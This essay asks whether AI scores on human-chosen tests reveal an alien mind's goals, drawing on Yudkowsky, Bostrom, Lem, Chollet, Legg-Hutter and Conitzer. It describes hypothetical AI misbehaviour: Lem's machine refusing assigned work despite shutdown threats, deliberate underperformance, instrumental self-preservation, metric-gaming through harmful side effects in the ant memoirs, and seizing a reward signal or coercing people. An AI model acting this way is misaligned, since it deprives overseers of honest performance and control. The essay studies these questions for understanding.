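# Whether performance that humans value tells us anything about the goals of an alien artificial mind

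## The question and the terms it needs

People rank artificial intelligence (AI) systems by how well they do things that people want done, such as proving theorems, writing software, winning games and answering examination questions. Human-valued performance is success, by human criteria, at tasks people chose because they care about the results. A system is "superhuman" at a task when it does the task better than humans do. But an artificial mind might have goals very unlike human ones and see no worth in any of these achievements. It is then unclear what people can learn from its scores about its abilities, its goals or how it will behave.

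### The Pebblesorters

*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), a short parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, describes an imaginary people, the Pebblesorters, who care only about piling pebbles into heaps of the correct size and scattering incorrect heaps. They eat so that they can sort pebbles, and they run an economy so that they can sort them efficiently. None of them can explain what makes a heap correct. They mostly agree about small heaps, accepting 23 and 29 and rejecting 8, but they disagree about larger ones. A leader named Biko once declared a heap of 91 correct, and educated Pebblesorters took centuries to reject his view. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957, which ended when a philosopher set out a heap of 103 pebbles beside a heap of 19.

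A heap is correct if its number of pebbles is prime, meaning that nobody can divide it into equal smaller heaps of more than one pebble each. The reader can work out this rule, though the Pebblesorters cannot. 91 is 7 × 13, and 1957 is 19 × 103, which is why the philosopher's two heaps were such a good argument. Yudkowsky never states the rule, and one reader admitted in the comments to missing it until somebody else mentioned primes.

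The Pebblesorters are about to build self-improving AI. A minority, the Heap Relativists, warn that a machine might decide in favour of heaps of 8. Everyone else finds this too silly to discuss. They point out that fish build no heaps at all, while their nearest evolutionary cousins, the Pebpanzees, manage heaps of 2 or 3 and occasionally make a 9 by mistake. Richer and better educated civilisations have agreed on larger heaps than their ancestors could. So they expect a superintelligence to build the best heaps of all. Even if Biko had designed a machine to make as many heaps of 91 as possible, they think it would see the mistake and rewrite its own goal once it was clever enough.

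The Pebblesorters' test of a mind measures a real ability. Whether 1957 is prime is a matter of fact, finding out takes some skill, and a creature that gets large heaps right can do something that a Pebpanzee can't. The test looks arbitrary to an outsider because the Pebblesorters treat this ability, out of everything a mind might be good at, as the one that counts. They also assume that any mind good enough at telling correct heaps from incorrect ones would want to build the correct ones. They have never had cause to doubt this, since every clever creature they have met was a Pebblesorter.

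Two readers disagreed about that assumption in the comments on *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*. One argued that a superintelligent machine would easily spot the primes, even if its makers had not, and so would never build a heap of 8, as long as they had programmed it to make correct heaps. The other replied that the first reader could also see that 8 was incorrect, and asked if that reader would now spend a lifetime building prime-numbered heaps. The reply seems right, because the first argument assumes that the machine has been given the goal of making correct heaps, and spotting the primes helps only someone who already has that goal.

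The Pebblesorters' reasoning sounds familiar if theorems replace heaps. The cleverest creatures that people know of care about mathematics, medicine, music and winning, but they are all human. The comparison is a little unfair to humans, because pebble heaps serve no purpose beyond the sorting, whereas writing software and planning long projects are useful for nearly anything. Even a mind with very strange goals might therefore have reason to be good at them, though it would still have no reason to think of them as achievements. And plenty of what people test and admire, such as chess, is not much use for anything else.

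In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, borrowed another of Yudkowsky's illustrations of this kind of mistake. The covers of old pulp magazines sometimes showed a giant insect-like alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had apparently treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, without asking whether a giant insect would find her attractive. We can make the same mistake when we call a theorem "worth proving", because its worth depends on who is judging.

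### A machine that lost interest

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem imagined a relevant case decades before the parable. The first version of his *Golem XIV* appeared in a Warsaw collection in 1973, as Bereś (2015) notes in *Potwór z Massachusetts*, and the complete book followed in 1981. In the story, the United States spends $276 billion on computers to take over military strategy. An early one, GOLEM VI, serves as supreme commander in war games and defeats an imaginary enemy led by the finest West Point graduates. GOLEM XIV is far more intelligent. When it is presented with the annual plans for nuclear attack, it tells the experts that American military supremacy does not interest it, and it does not change its position when they threaten to dismantle it. It ends up lecturing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on humanity and on itself. A still more powerful machine, HONEST ANNIE,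 accepts nine months of education and then stops answering anybody.

If the generals had ranked these three machines by their work on war plans, GOLEM VI, the least intelligent of the three, would have come first. HONEST ANNIE would have scored no higher than a machine that couldn't make war plans at all.

Lem also saw that an observer could make the opposite mistake and take human-looking behaviour for a human-like character. The book includes mock instructions for people about to talk to the machine, some of which are reproduced on Lem.pl's *Golem XIV* page. According to these, GOLEM has no personality or character in any sense that people would intuitively understand. It may act as though it had both, for reasons of its own that its human hosts mostly do not know. The story is not evidence about real machines, but it is useful because it separates things that a single score combines.

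### Three uses of the yardstick

People use performance they value to judge what a system can do. They also use it, often without noticing, to judge what the system wants and to guess what it will do when nobody has set it a task. These are three separate questions, and an answer to one may not hold for the others.

Someone can do a task well without liking it or continuing it once the reason to do it is gone. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that nobody would credit a typical person with a "drive" to fill in tax returns, although most people have good reason to do it. If the tax office graded returns, a high mark would be decent evidence that a person can add up and follow instructions, but no evidence that the person likes filling in returns. If the tax office closed, even the people with the best marks would stop. An amateur violinist is different. Her playing shows skill, her years of unpaid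 practice suggest that she likes music, and there is a fair chance that she plays when no one is listening. In her case, one good performance is evidence for much the same answer to all three questions.

Observers can tell the two cases apart because they already know a lot about people, including why adults pay taxes and what tends to keep amateurs practising. With an artificial mind, that background knowledge may be missing, or at least unsafe to rely on, as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki warned in *An Alien Mind* (2026).

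### Goals, reward and alien values

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps bring about something else. Here, an agent "wants" something if that goal shapes what it decides to do, whether or not it has feelings. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for artificial agents because it suggests an inner tug that willpower can resist.

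Bostrom's example is survival. People usually place some final value on staying alive, but a designer could build an artificial agent that placed none on it. If the agent had a final goal that stretched into the future, such as counting something very numerous, it would still have an instrumental reason to survive, because in many situations it could do more for that goal if it were still around to act. Its behaviour when avoiding destruction would look much like a frightened human's. The difference would appear once survival stopped being useful. He points out that software that can make exact duplicates of itself need not care much what happens to any particular copy, as long as something carries on with the goal.

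Doing well on a test can also be a final goal, as when a violinist plays well because she wants the music for its own sake, or an instrumental one, as when a taxpayer adds correctly to avoid a fine.

In machine learning, reward is the number that training uses to strengthen some behaviour over other behaviour. It is part of the training procedure, although the everyday word suggests something the system wants. A system whose behaviour earned a lot of reward might afterwards want reward, success at the task, or something else that accompanied both during training, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

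Alien values are final goals that differ from human ones in content or structure, so that human reasons for acting do not explain them. Differences of content are easier to imagine than differences of structure. Bostrom imagines one AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and another whose only final goal is to calculate more digits of pi. Structural differences concern what values are about, how they trade off against each other, or how they cohere.

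An artificial mind may be stranger than the word "alien" suggests. Bostrom reasons that a creature from another planet would presumably have evolved, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, injury, its offspring or even its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake, and intelligence does not obviously rule out such a mind. By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which leaves the ends open. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal.

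The pi machine also shows that a mind with alien values can produce good results by human standards. Some people admire long calculations of pi, and the machine might well hold the record for the longest one without caring, or even knowing, that the record exists.

### A simple model of a score

A test score depends on ability and effort. Effort depends on how much the agent values doing well, as an end or as a means, weighed against the drawbacks of trying. A person's effort consists of attention and hours of work, while a machine's might be computing time or the number of approaches it tries before answering.

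Let *a* be ability, meaning the score that the agent would get if it tried its hardest. Let *e* be effort, from 0 (no attempt) to 1 (everything it has). Then:

score = *a* × *e*

Let *v* be what each point of the score is worth to the agent. This is the sum of two parts, the worth of a point as an end and its worth as a means. Suppose that effort becomes steadily more expensive as the agent tries harder, so that the total cost, in the same units as *v*, is 50*e*². The agent then chooses the effort that makes this quantity as large as possible:

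*v* × *a* × *e* − 50*e*²

The best choice works out at *e* = *va*/100, or full effort if that comes to more than 1.

A machine might have an ability of 100 and no interest in the test for its own sake. Each point is still worth 0.4 to it, perhaps because its makers keep high scorers running. Its effort is then 0.4 × 100/100 = 0.4, and it scores 40. A second machine might have an ability of only 40 but value each point for its own sake, at 3 a point. The formula gives 3 × 40/100 = 1.2, which is above the maximum effort of 1, so it tries its hardest and also scores 40.

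| | Able but indifferent | Keen but weak |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 100 | 40 |
| Worth of a point as an end | 0 | 3 |
| Worth of a point as a means | 0.4 | 0 |
| Effort | 0.4 | 1 |
| Score | 40 | 40 |
| Score if each point is worth twice as much | 80 | 40 |
| Score if doing well brings no outside benefit | 0 | 40 |

Someone who saw only the two scores of 40 couldn't tell these machines apart. One is far more capable, but only the weaker one wants to do well for its own sake, and only it would continue if the makers left. Raising the stakes would reveal the difference in ability, and removing the outside benefit would reveal the difference in goals. HONEST ANNIE also fits the model, because if *v* is zero, the score is zero at any level of ability.

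An agent's score depends on the burden of effort as much as on its motives. Suppose that burden were 20*e*² for the indifferent machine instead of 50*e*². The machine would then try its hardest and score 100, although it cared no more about the test than before. Indifference therefore lowers a score only when the burden of effort is enough to outweigh whatever use the agent has for doing well.

For humans, part of *v* is often a positional preference, a desire to do better than someone else, apart from any other benefit of doing well. This preference is a large part of why "superhuman" sounds desirable. A machine without it would have no reason to treat the human level as special. If its makers kept every machine that scored 60 or more, and it wanted nothing else from the test, a sixty-first point would have no value to it, whether the best human had scored 50 or 90.

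In the model, the agent chooses how hard to try, but some systems may make no such choice. The model also treats ability as fixed at the time of the test, although ability depends partly on earlier effort. A person may be bad at chess because they never saw the point of practising. But a trainer picks a machine's tasks and sets its reward, so the machine could become very good at something it never had any reason of its own to learn.

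## How human interests enter the measurement of intelligence

Someone has to choose a test before a machine can get a score. The choice matters most for terms like "human-level" and "superhuman", which seem to describe a whole mind, although the evidence for them always comes from particular tasks.

### What counts as superhuman

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all "domains of interest". The definition doesn't specify whose interest counts, and human readers assume their own. If the only domain of interest were calculating pi, as it would be for Bostrom's pi machine, any fast program for calculating pi would already be a superintelligence.

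Some definitions are more specific about the tasks. OpenAI's charter describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) note in *Unsocial Intelligence* that this assumes other kinds of work are less valuable. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale called Levels of AGI, which runs from Level 0 (no AI) to Level 5 (superhuman). They wanted tasks that reflect what people value beyond money. In the version of the scale in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a Level 4 system performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults and a Level 5 system outperforms every human. The scale rates breadth separately, so the chess computer Deep Blue reaches Level 4 only as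 a narrow system.

This scale depends on humans in two ways, because people choose the tasks and performance is measured against other people's. Scores are percentiles of skilled adults, so they are undefined for a task that no human has ever attempted. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later framework from Google DeepMind, relies just as much on humans, since it starts from a list of the important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match.

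Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for one with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains "of human interest and activity". An ASI should at least reliably beat a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time. They fix the technology at 2010 because human performance rises as tools improve. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at anything by building one and giving it the problem.

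Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, under which a system is an ASI if it does about as well alone as with help from a large group of humans. They remark that getting results that humans find useful and worthwhile from such a system would still require humans.

A test for this level would be hard to write. The examiners would need problems that an entire research field could not solve in a decade, and a way to recognise the right answers. Some problems meet both requirements, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. But if a superintelligence proposed a new constitution for a country, the examiners might have to wait fifty years to judge how well it worked.

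### Why Chollet wants a human frame of reference

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that measuring intelligence requires a human yardstick. He starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that any two problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, with each counting equally. Any method, including human intelligence, can therefore beat random guessing on some problems only by doing worse on others.

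Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well tend to swim and throw well too, so a statistician could extract a general fitness factor from their results, much as psychologists extract a general factor from intelligence tests. But even a very fit person would soon die on the surface of Venus. He thinks the human mind is general in the same limited way. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a flat map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a programmer could write. They are excellent at packing shapes in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four.

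These limits don't show up in intelligence tests because the tests contain only tasks humans can do. Psychologists also validate the tests by checking that scores predict things humans value, such as success at school. Chollet concludes that any measure of intelligence needs a scope, the range of tasks it covers, and that the value of one scope over another is subjective. He would use human-relevant tasks because they are currently the only scope people can "meaningfully approach and assess". He does not deny that very different intelligences could exist or have value.

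The theorem supports only part of this argument. It applies when all problems count equally, and Chollet accepts that the practically relevant problems in our universe, with its particular physical laws, are not distributed that way. So the theorem shows that a measure needs some scope, but not that the scope must be human. The case for a human scope depends on what human examiners can understand and mark. That is a good practical reason for humans to use human tasks, but an examiner from another species could use the same reasoning to defend a different test.

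Chollet's formula shows exactly where the human contribution goes. Leaving out some averaging, each task adds this amount to a system's intelligence:

task value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test demands something beyond what worked in training. Priors are the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task, with value times skill equal to 1 and difficulty equal to 0.6 for both. If priors and experience add up to 0.5 for one system and 1.5 for the other, the task adds 1.2 to the first system's intelligence and only 0.4 to the second's.

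Chollet distrusts a high score at any single task. When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are intelligent, because they had to learn chess with the same mind they use to learn everything else. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but its methods did not carry over to anything except similar board games.

The examiner picks the task value in the formula. Chollet says that this value defines the "subjective frame of reference" of the whole measure, and to evaluate human-like intelligence he would set it to zero for tasks irrelevant to human experience. He also assumes that the system aims at high skill, and says he does not try to model why. In the simple model of a score given earlier, this assumption amounts to fixing effort at 1.

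### From coloured grids to ARC-AGI-3

Chollet based a set of puzzles called ARC, now known as ARC-AGI, on his argument. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles avoid language and school learning and rely only on "core knowledge", the assumptions that humans seem to have from birth about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

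Human interests enter ARC through the knowledge it assumes. This influence is less obvious than in a test of medicine or programming, because hardly anyone cares about coloured grids for their own sake. Chollet says that a system with less of this knowledge would be at a disadvantage. A very capable mind that did not divide the world into objects might do badly at ARC for that reason alone.

OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on the original kind of puzzle, at an estimated computing cost of $346,000. Pfister and Jud (2025) argue in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* that this was weaker evidence of general intelligence than it looked. Every puzzle has one correct answer, and the solver can test a proposed rule on the example pairs before submitting anything. A machine can therefore try huge numbers of combinations of known operations until one fits. Few problems outside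 the test allow this; a doctor, for example, can't try every combination of drugs on a patient to find one that works.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, partly addresses this criticism. It replaces the grids with small interactive environments without instructions. The system has to explore, work out how each environment behaves and infer what counts as winning. Inferring what counts as winning tests whether a system can guess a goal that human designers had in mind. A mind with alien values could be good at this, but it would have to treat the designers' goal as a fact to discover, since it might never have thought of such a goal itself.

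Humans can solve all the environments in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The best AI score at its release was about 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In July, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% for that model. On 3 September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes situations to a model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

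Within six months, scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test built to be easy for humans and hard for machines, rose from almost zero to well over 50%, or to nearly 100%, depending on the harness. This is strong evidence that the newer systems can learn unfamiliar tasks of the kind humans find easy. It is much weaker evidence about tasks that do not start from human core knowledge, because ARC-AGI-3 deliberately excludes them.

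### Choosing tasks is choosing values

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues dispute that experts can settle the choice of tasks as a technical matter. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Calling behaviour intelligent is partly saying that it is desirable, and people disagree about what is desirable.

How intelligent a machine is judged to be can depend on which tasks people choose to count. The Levels of AGI framework leaves out physical tasks, while Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine must walk into an average American home and make coffee. A system that could prove theorems but not make the coffee would rank near the top under the framework and fail Wozniak's test. Two prominent researchers declared in 2023 that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, though they acknowledged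 that the models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Other researchers consider arithmetic and logic essential.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also criticise Chollet for assuming that a single space of tasks fits "the human experience". He had already conceded that task values are subjective, so the two sides are closer than they seem. The remaining objection is that "human" covers billions of people who want different things. A research laboratory's list of human-relevant tasks is likely to include a lot of programming and little care work, such as looking after a toddler. The critics think that values cannot be removed from the definition, and they want researchers to state those values and involve more people in choosing them.

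A small example shows what is at stake when the tasks go beyond human ones. System A scores 0.9 on tasks that humans chose and 0.2 on other tasks. System B scores 0.3 and 0.95. Their overall scores depend on how much weight each group of tasks gets:

| Weight on human-chosen tasks | Weight on other tasks | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
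| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.82 |

System A leads whenever the human-chosen tasks get more than about 56% of the weight. Both systems are the same in every row, so further testing of them could not show which row is right.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that if the set of all tasks a computer could represent seems too broad, it can be restricted to tasks of "current and future human interest". A hard restriction excludes all other tasks, as in the first row, while a soft one gives them less weight. They warn that a hard restriction would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees behind their theory. Including future interests is also difficult because nobody knows what people will care about in a century, and advanced AI might well influence it.

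### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid human tasks altogether. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they surveyed definitions by psychologists and others and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then made the range as wide as they could, by including every environment that a computer could simulate. The formula is:

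Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π stands for the agent's policy, the rule that determines its next action from everything that has happened so far. Υ(π) is the intelligence of an agent with that policy. μ stands for an environment, and Σ means we add up the results for all computable environments. After each action, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, usually with later rewards counting for less.

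K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each additional bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting with Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. The weights also avoid the No Free Lunch theorem, because the problems no longer count equally.

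The result is very different from a human examination. A realistic simulation of a hospital would need an enormously long program, so it would carry almost no weight. An agent could fail completely at medicine with no noticeable effect on its universal intelligence, as long as it did well in simpler environments.

Universal intelligence removes human tasks from the test, but it still measures success at goals that somebody else has set. *Universal Intelligence* briefly discusses agents that have no objective or no desire to use their intelligence. Legg and Hutter set these cases aside because they say such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. Their agent also needs some way to find out what its goal is. They use a reward signal because they do not want to assume that the agent understands language, since even a dog or a cat gets little from a verbal explanation.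 The goal therefore comes from the environment and not from the agent. A pi machine would do well in an environment that rewarded something else only if it had a use for the reward.

The weights also raise problems. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The appeal does seem to stretch the principle. A preference for simple hypotheses may help an agent decide what to believe, but it is not obvious why simple tasks should count for more in measuring its intelligence.

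A more damaging objection concerns the language in which people write the programs. An environment may have a short program in one language and a long one in another. Choosing a language means choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching machines changes the complexity of any environment by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. This is harmless when predicting a sequence of data, because the choice adds only a limited number of mistakes. In a universal intelligence score, though, the complexity is an exponent, so a difference of 100 bits can multiply the weight of an environment by 2^100, a 31-digit number.

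Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how strongly an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. For any policy that a computer can follow, such as "always do nothing", they build a reference machine that gives a huge weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent sticks to the policy, but gives no further reward after the first departure from it. On that machine, the agent that always does nothing comes arbitrarily close to the maximum score. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to be the most intelligent possible, can come arbitrarily close to the minimum on a reference machine that suits its policy badly enough.

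Experience would not correct an agent that believed in this peculiar environment. The agent could learn that doing something is safe only by doing it, and it expects to lose every future reward if it does. Leike and Hutter conclude that the Legg-Hutter score is "entirely subjective", which is one of the strongest objections to a measure that Hutter himself helped create.

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and a sensible person would not choose them. But to exclude them, we would need an account of which machines are natural, and Leike and Hutter saw no prospect of one. In practice, people would probably pick a language that seems simple to them. That choice would again reflect a human preference, though a much weaker one than the preference for chess or paid work.

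Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, list universal intelligence as an example of "presuming value-neutrality", which means treating a goal as purely technical when it involves social and ethical choices. This criticism seems only partly fair, because favouring short programs is not a political choice in the way that favouring economically valuable work is. Favouring short programs would become a political choice if a laboratory decided to build whatever scored highest and ignored the effects on people.

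In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe the measure as "non-anthropocentric", meaning that it does not centre on humans, but they acknowledge that it is hard to turn into a practical test. No program can calculate the score exactly. Programs can only produce estimates that approach the true value in the long run. *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses the universal score as theoretical background, but it relies on tasks of human interest to describe in ordinary words what an ASI would be able to do.

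### Optimization power

Yudkowsky suggested a measure that takes the goal from the agent itself. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he proposed ranking all the possible outcomes from best to worst by the agent's own preferences. We then count how many outcomes are at least as good as the one that the agent brought about. If there are very few, the agent has hit a small target. The measure expresses this in bits:

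optimization power = log₂ (all possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes, all counting equally, and the agent achieves its fourth favourite. Four outcomes are at least as good, and 1,024 divided by 4 is 256, or 2⁸, so the agent gets 8 bits. If humans would rank the same outcome 600th, then by their ranking the agent gets log₂(1,024/600), or about 0.77 bits, which is less than the 1 bit for just landing in the better half of the outcomes. A human judge would see a result slightly worse than the middle of the list and might conclude that the agent was incompetent or had not been trying to do anything.

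This measure comes closer than universal intelligence to what we want to know about an alien mind, because it does not penalise the agent for having strange goals. But to use it, we need to know how the agent ranks the possible outcomes, and we can't work that out from the outcome alone. If we assumed that a rock wanted to stay where it is, then staying there would be the best of, say, 1,024 possible outcomes, and the rock would score a perfect 10 bits. The ranking has to rest on other evidence, such as what the agent does in different circumstances. Even with the right ranking, one good outcome might be luck, so we would want to see the agent succeed repeatedly.

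An agent can also perform well by human standards while showing little optimization power toward its own goals. It might bring about the fourth-best outcome on the human list as a side effect of something it was doing badly. People would be delighted and credit it with 8 bits, but that score would not measure how well it had pursued its own aims.

### A test written by ants

All these measures assume that somebody can describe the tasks or the outcomes. That assumption may fail if the mind is far more capable than its examiners. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, explores such a gap in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* by imagining memoirs by humans who serve ants and do what the ants would want, as far as ants have concepts for it. He is writing about how to instruct a superintelligence, but the memoirs apply equally well to examining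 one.

In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ant colonies and kill anteaters with spears, and they do both very well. When the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans don't know what to do because they have never studied disease. This doesn't trouble them much, since they still do their tasks well. In another memoir, the humans have studied nature in their spare time and quickly identify a fungus as the cause, but they still perform only the usual services. An ant examiner who graded humans on building bridges and killing anteaters would give both groups the same grade, although only the second group has discovered infectious disease.

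A high grade might also come from something that the examiner could not imagine. In the second memoir, humans cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside the ant colonies because they find killing anteaters there so satisfying. The number of dead anteaters must have been excellent by the ants' standard. The ants have no concept of an anteater farm, but they would have hated the arrangement if they had understood it.

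The ants could improve their test by marking results and ignoring methods. They can prefer a living colony to a dead one without a theory of infection, so a test of survival would reward medical knowledge that no ant could understand. Human examiners can likewise judge a new drug by its results when nobody understands how it works. But this helps only when the examiner can recognise the result. In the last memoir, a human engineer works on sending ants through space at nearly the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. No ant could set that as an examination question or judge whether it was a good idea.

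The analogy may exaggerate the gap between people and future machines. Humans have language and science, and they can study a difficult answer for years, perhaps with the help of other machines. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will stay within what people could eventually understand, but he doubts that we could be confident of this, because people still struggle to understand quantum physics intuitively a century after its development. If he is right, a human test would miss some abilities that its authors could not even identify.

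### Correct proofs and interesting theorems

Human examiners have the best chance of keeping up in mathematics, because software can check a proof that no person has read. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Genewein and colleagues mention the manuscripts as the kind of work that anyone might one day get for only a few dollars.

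When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, whatever the proof's author wanted or its reader thinks. In this respect the proof is like a Pebblesorter's heap, whose size is either prime or not. A mind with alien values could produce the proof, and another with different alien values could check it. Some human judgement is still needed to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the question mathematicians asked.

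Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem is interesting. Mathematicians care about a result because it answers an old question, connects two fields or makes other proofs easier, and they often disagree. Some of these reasons might appeal to other minds. A theorem that shortens many later proofs is useful to anyone who needs those proofs, but the age of a question matters only to people who know its history. Lean would accept a proof that 1957 is 19 × 103 as readily as a proof of a conjecture that people had worked on for a century. A machine could therefore fill 722 manuscripts with such multiplications without making a mistake.

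## How an artificial mind's values could differ in structure from human values

A stamp collector and a birdwatcher want different things, but their values have much the same structure. Both would get bored if they found the same thing every day, are prouder of rare finds than common ones, and probably compare themselves with others who share their hobby. An artificial mind that wanted stamps could still differ from them in all these respects.

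Evolutionary accounts suggest why people's values are so alike. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, informally divide human values into what people share with other mammals, what human cognition adds, and what several thousand years of social and cultural history have added. The mammalian part includes attachment, anger, territoriality and playfulness. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, begins further back, with the fact that a living thing dies unless it keeps feeding and repairing itself. An animal that tested every berry by eating it would eventually eat a poisonous one. Evolution gave animals tastes that act as proxies for danger, so they spit out a bitter berry before it can harm them.

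An artificial mind need not have this history. Heylighen argues that language models have no drive of their own to survive or dominate, although they absorb human values from the text they learn from. If he is right, a mind trained on human writing may be much less alien than one built another way.

### What the values are about

People care about several kinds of thing at once. A mathematician may want a theorem to be proved, want to prove it honestly, and look forward to the pleasure of finishing. She seldom has to choose between these because an honest proof usually gives her all three.

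Humans tend to care about outcomes, actions and rewards together, but a machine might care about only one of them. Suppose someone asks three machines to prove the same theorem. The first cares only about outcomes and wants a proof to exist. If it finds one in a library, it is satisfied, even though someone else did the work. The second cares only about a kind of action, such as carrying out valid steps of reasoning. A copy in the library makes no difference to it, and it would be just as content deriving something useless. The third cares only about its own reward, so it proves the theorem only if there is no easier way to increase that reward. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, an introductory essay on how training might shape a system's values, warns that a powerful enough machine of the third kind might seize control of its reward signal or force people to give it more reward.

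All three machines could produce the same proof, but only the first cares that the theorem has been proved. Unlike the mathematician, none of them cares about having been the one to prove it.

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky discusses how much would be lost if a future mind inherited human values with a piece missing. He describes a mind that enjoys nearly all the feelings humans enjoy but lacks the idea that those feelings should be about anything real. It would feel that it had made an important discovery without having discovered anything, and it would have no use for mathematics once it had found a quicker route to that feeling. He also imagines the reverse, a mind that makes real discoveries with nobody inside to enjoy them. It might be an excellent mathematician, though Yudkowsky admits that he does not know whether such a mind is possible.

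### Satiety and boredom

Most human wants can be satisfied, at least for a while; hardly anybody who has eaten three dinners wants a fourth. Heylighen cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who thought of achieving a goal as keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits, which is very different from maximizing one of them. People also trade their values off against each other. Somebody buying a chair considers its price, comfort, safety and looks, and will accept a slightly uglier chair if it is much cheaper.

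A small example shows how much depends on the form of the trade-off. An agent has 100 hours to divide among music, chess, mathematics and gardening. Suppose first that it values each activity at the square root of the hours spent on it, so that every extra hour adds less than the one before. An even split gives 4 × √25 = 20, while spending all the hours on one activity gives √100 = 10. Now suppose instead that every hour is worth the same however many have gone before, 1 unit for most activities and 1.01 for gardening:

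| How the agent values hours | 25 hours on each | 100 hours of gardening |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of square roots | 20 | 10 |
| Linear, with gardening 1% better | 100.25 | 101 |

The linear agent gardens for all 100 hours. It only slightly prefers gardening, but another hour of gardening never becomes worth less to it than an hour of chess. If the square-root agent also found gardening 1% better, it would garden for about 25.4 hours and spend about 24.9 hours on each of the other activities.

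Boredom gives humans a preference for novelty over time. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost every human value except this one. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. He argues that human value has several dimensions like this, and that losing just one could leave a future almost worthless by what he acknowledges are human standards. The mind itself would not object. The example makes it plausible that one missing value could do a lot of damage, but it doesn't show how likely a real system is to lack boredom and keep the rest. His *In Praise of Boredom* lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three most important human qualities.

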